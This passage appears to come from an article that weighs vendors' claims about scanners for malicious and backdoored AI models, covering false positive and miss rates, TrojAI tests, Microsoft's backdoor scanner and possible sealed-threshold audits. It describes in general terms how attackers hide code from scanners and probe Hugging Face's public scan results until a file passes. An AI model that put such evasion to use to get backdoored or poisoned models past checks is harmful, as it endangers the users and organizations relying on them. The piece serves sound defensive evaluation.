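| JFrog: 25 "zero-day" malicious models | Models that only JFrog's scanner identified as malicious | How many malicious models only other scanners identified |
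| Protect AI: 4.47 million model versions scanned | Versions in 1.41 million repositories | How accurate the scans were |
| Protect AI: 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | Alarms of every kind, about seven per flagged model | How many of the models were harmful |

The two figures of 96% are easy to confuse. Suppose other scanners flag 1,000 models and 960 of them are harmless. A scanner that eliminates 96% of those false alarms still raises 38 of them. If it also flags all 40 harmful models, slightly more than half of its alarms are correct. If it misses 20 of the harmful models, only about a third are correct, but the vendor can still advertise the same 96%.

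The two companies also disagree about what a false positive is. Protect AI treats any model that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog extracts the code and tries to judge what it does. Flagging a model that runs harmless code when loaded is therefore correct under Protect AI's policy but a false positive under JFrog's. JFrog's figure for other scanners' errors partly measures this disagreement.

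JFrog is also strict about what counts as a miss. One of its examples is a model that opens the Windows calculator, which is harmless but proves that the model can run commands. Other scanners had marked the model "suspicious", but JFrog counts this as a false negative because the label is too vague. JFrog has a point, since users may well ignore a label that more than 28,000 models had at the time, including a legitimate one with 3 million monthly downloads. Still, anyone comparing miss rates needs to know whether a warning counts as a detection.

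JFrog's technical documentation is more cautious than its announcements. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious models aren't marked.

Protect AI has a better answer than most vendors to the question about informed attackers. Its huntr program pays outside researchers to find security flaws in AI software. The program has received more than 200 reports about flaws in model files since October 2024, and some described ways to hide hostile code from common scanning techniques. The company says it used these reports to improve its scanner. This is valuable evidence that the scanner now covers known tricks, but it doesn't show how often the scanner would miss a new one.

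### A "low false-positive rate"

In a February 2026 post, Microsoft says that its backdoor scanner "maintains a low false-positive rate" but gives no figure. It could have given the result from the accompanying paper, "no false alarms on 13 clean models", which is almost as short and much more informative. A figure is especially useful here because Microsoft describes the scanner as a step toward detecting backdoored models at scale.

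Microsoft is unusually open on most of the other questions. Its post separates hostile code from learned behavior and says the scanner is for the latter. It gives the range of model sizes, names some of the fine-tuning methods, lists the scanner's main limitations, and refers readers to a paper with the full method. The main weakness is on held-out triggers, because all 41 backdoored models in the main test had the same trigger and payload.

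### What vendors can reasonably keep secret

Vendors have a good reason not to publish every detection rule. An attacker who knows which functions a scanner forbids can look for one that isn't on the list. In an example from Protect AI, a researcher found a flaw in Keras, a popular machine-learning library, that let a model run code despite the library's protections. Protect AI's scanner was warning about affected models before the flaw became public, so publishing the rule then would have revealed the flaw to attackers.

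However, an attacker can test files against a scanner without knowing its rules. Because Hugging Face displays scan results publicly, an attacker can upload several versions of a malicious file and see which ones pass. TrojAI's teams got the same kind of feedback from their scores. Secret rules may slow an attacker down, but a vendor should still test against one who keeps trying.

Good tests also take a lot of computing time. Training one of TrojAI's simpler image classifiers took between five and ten hours on a high-end GPU, and larger models took longer. At that rate, training the 300 clean models needed to show a false positive rate below 1% would take 1,500 to 3,000 GPU hours. A small company may be unable to train that many for every model family, but it can still say how many models it tested.

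A detector that misses a third of backdoors could still be worth buying, as long as the buyer knows the miss rate and keeps other checks in place. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component of a wider defense, and Reese and colleagues advise organizations to combine checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while it runs.

A vendor can answer all seven questions without publishing its rules. The number of test models, their makers, the definition of an alarm and the overall error rates would help an attacker little. More detailed results could help more. For example, if a scanner misses every rank-8 adapter, attackers would learn what to use if the vendor announced this, so the vendor might tell its customers privately and publish the result after fixing the problem.

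A vendor can prove that it fixed its threshold in advance by putting the detector and the threshold into one sealed file and publishing the file's SHA-256 hash before an outside tester chooses the models. The tester would check that the file matches the hash, run the detector on hidden models and publish only the scores. TrojAI has ended, but the software that ran its tests is public, so another organization could offer this service without starting from scratch.

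Buyers can run a small test for false alarms without any poisoned models. A company that has fine-tuned 30 models on data it trusts can run the product on all of them. If the product flags six, the company can expect false alarms on about one in five of its clean models, a rate that may be more relevant to it than the one the vendor publishes.
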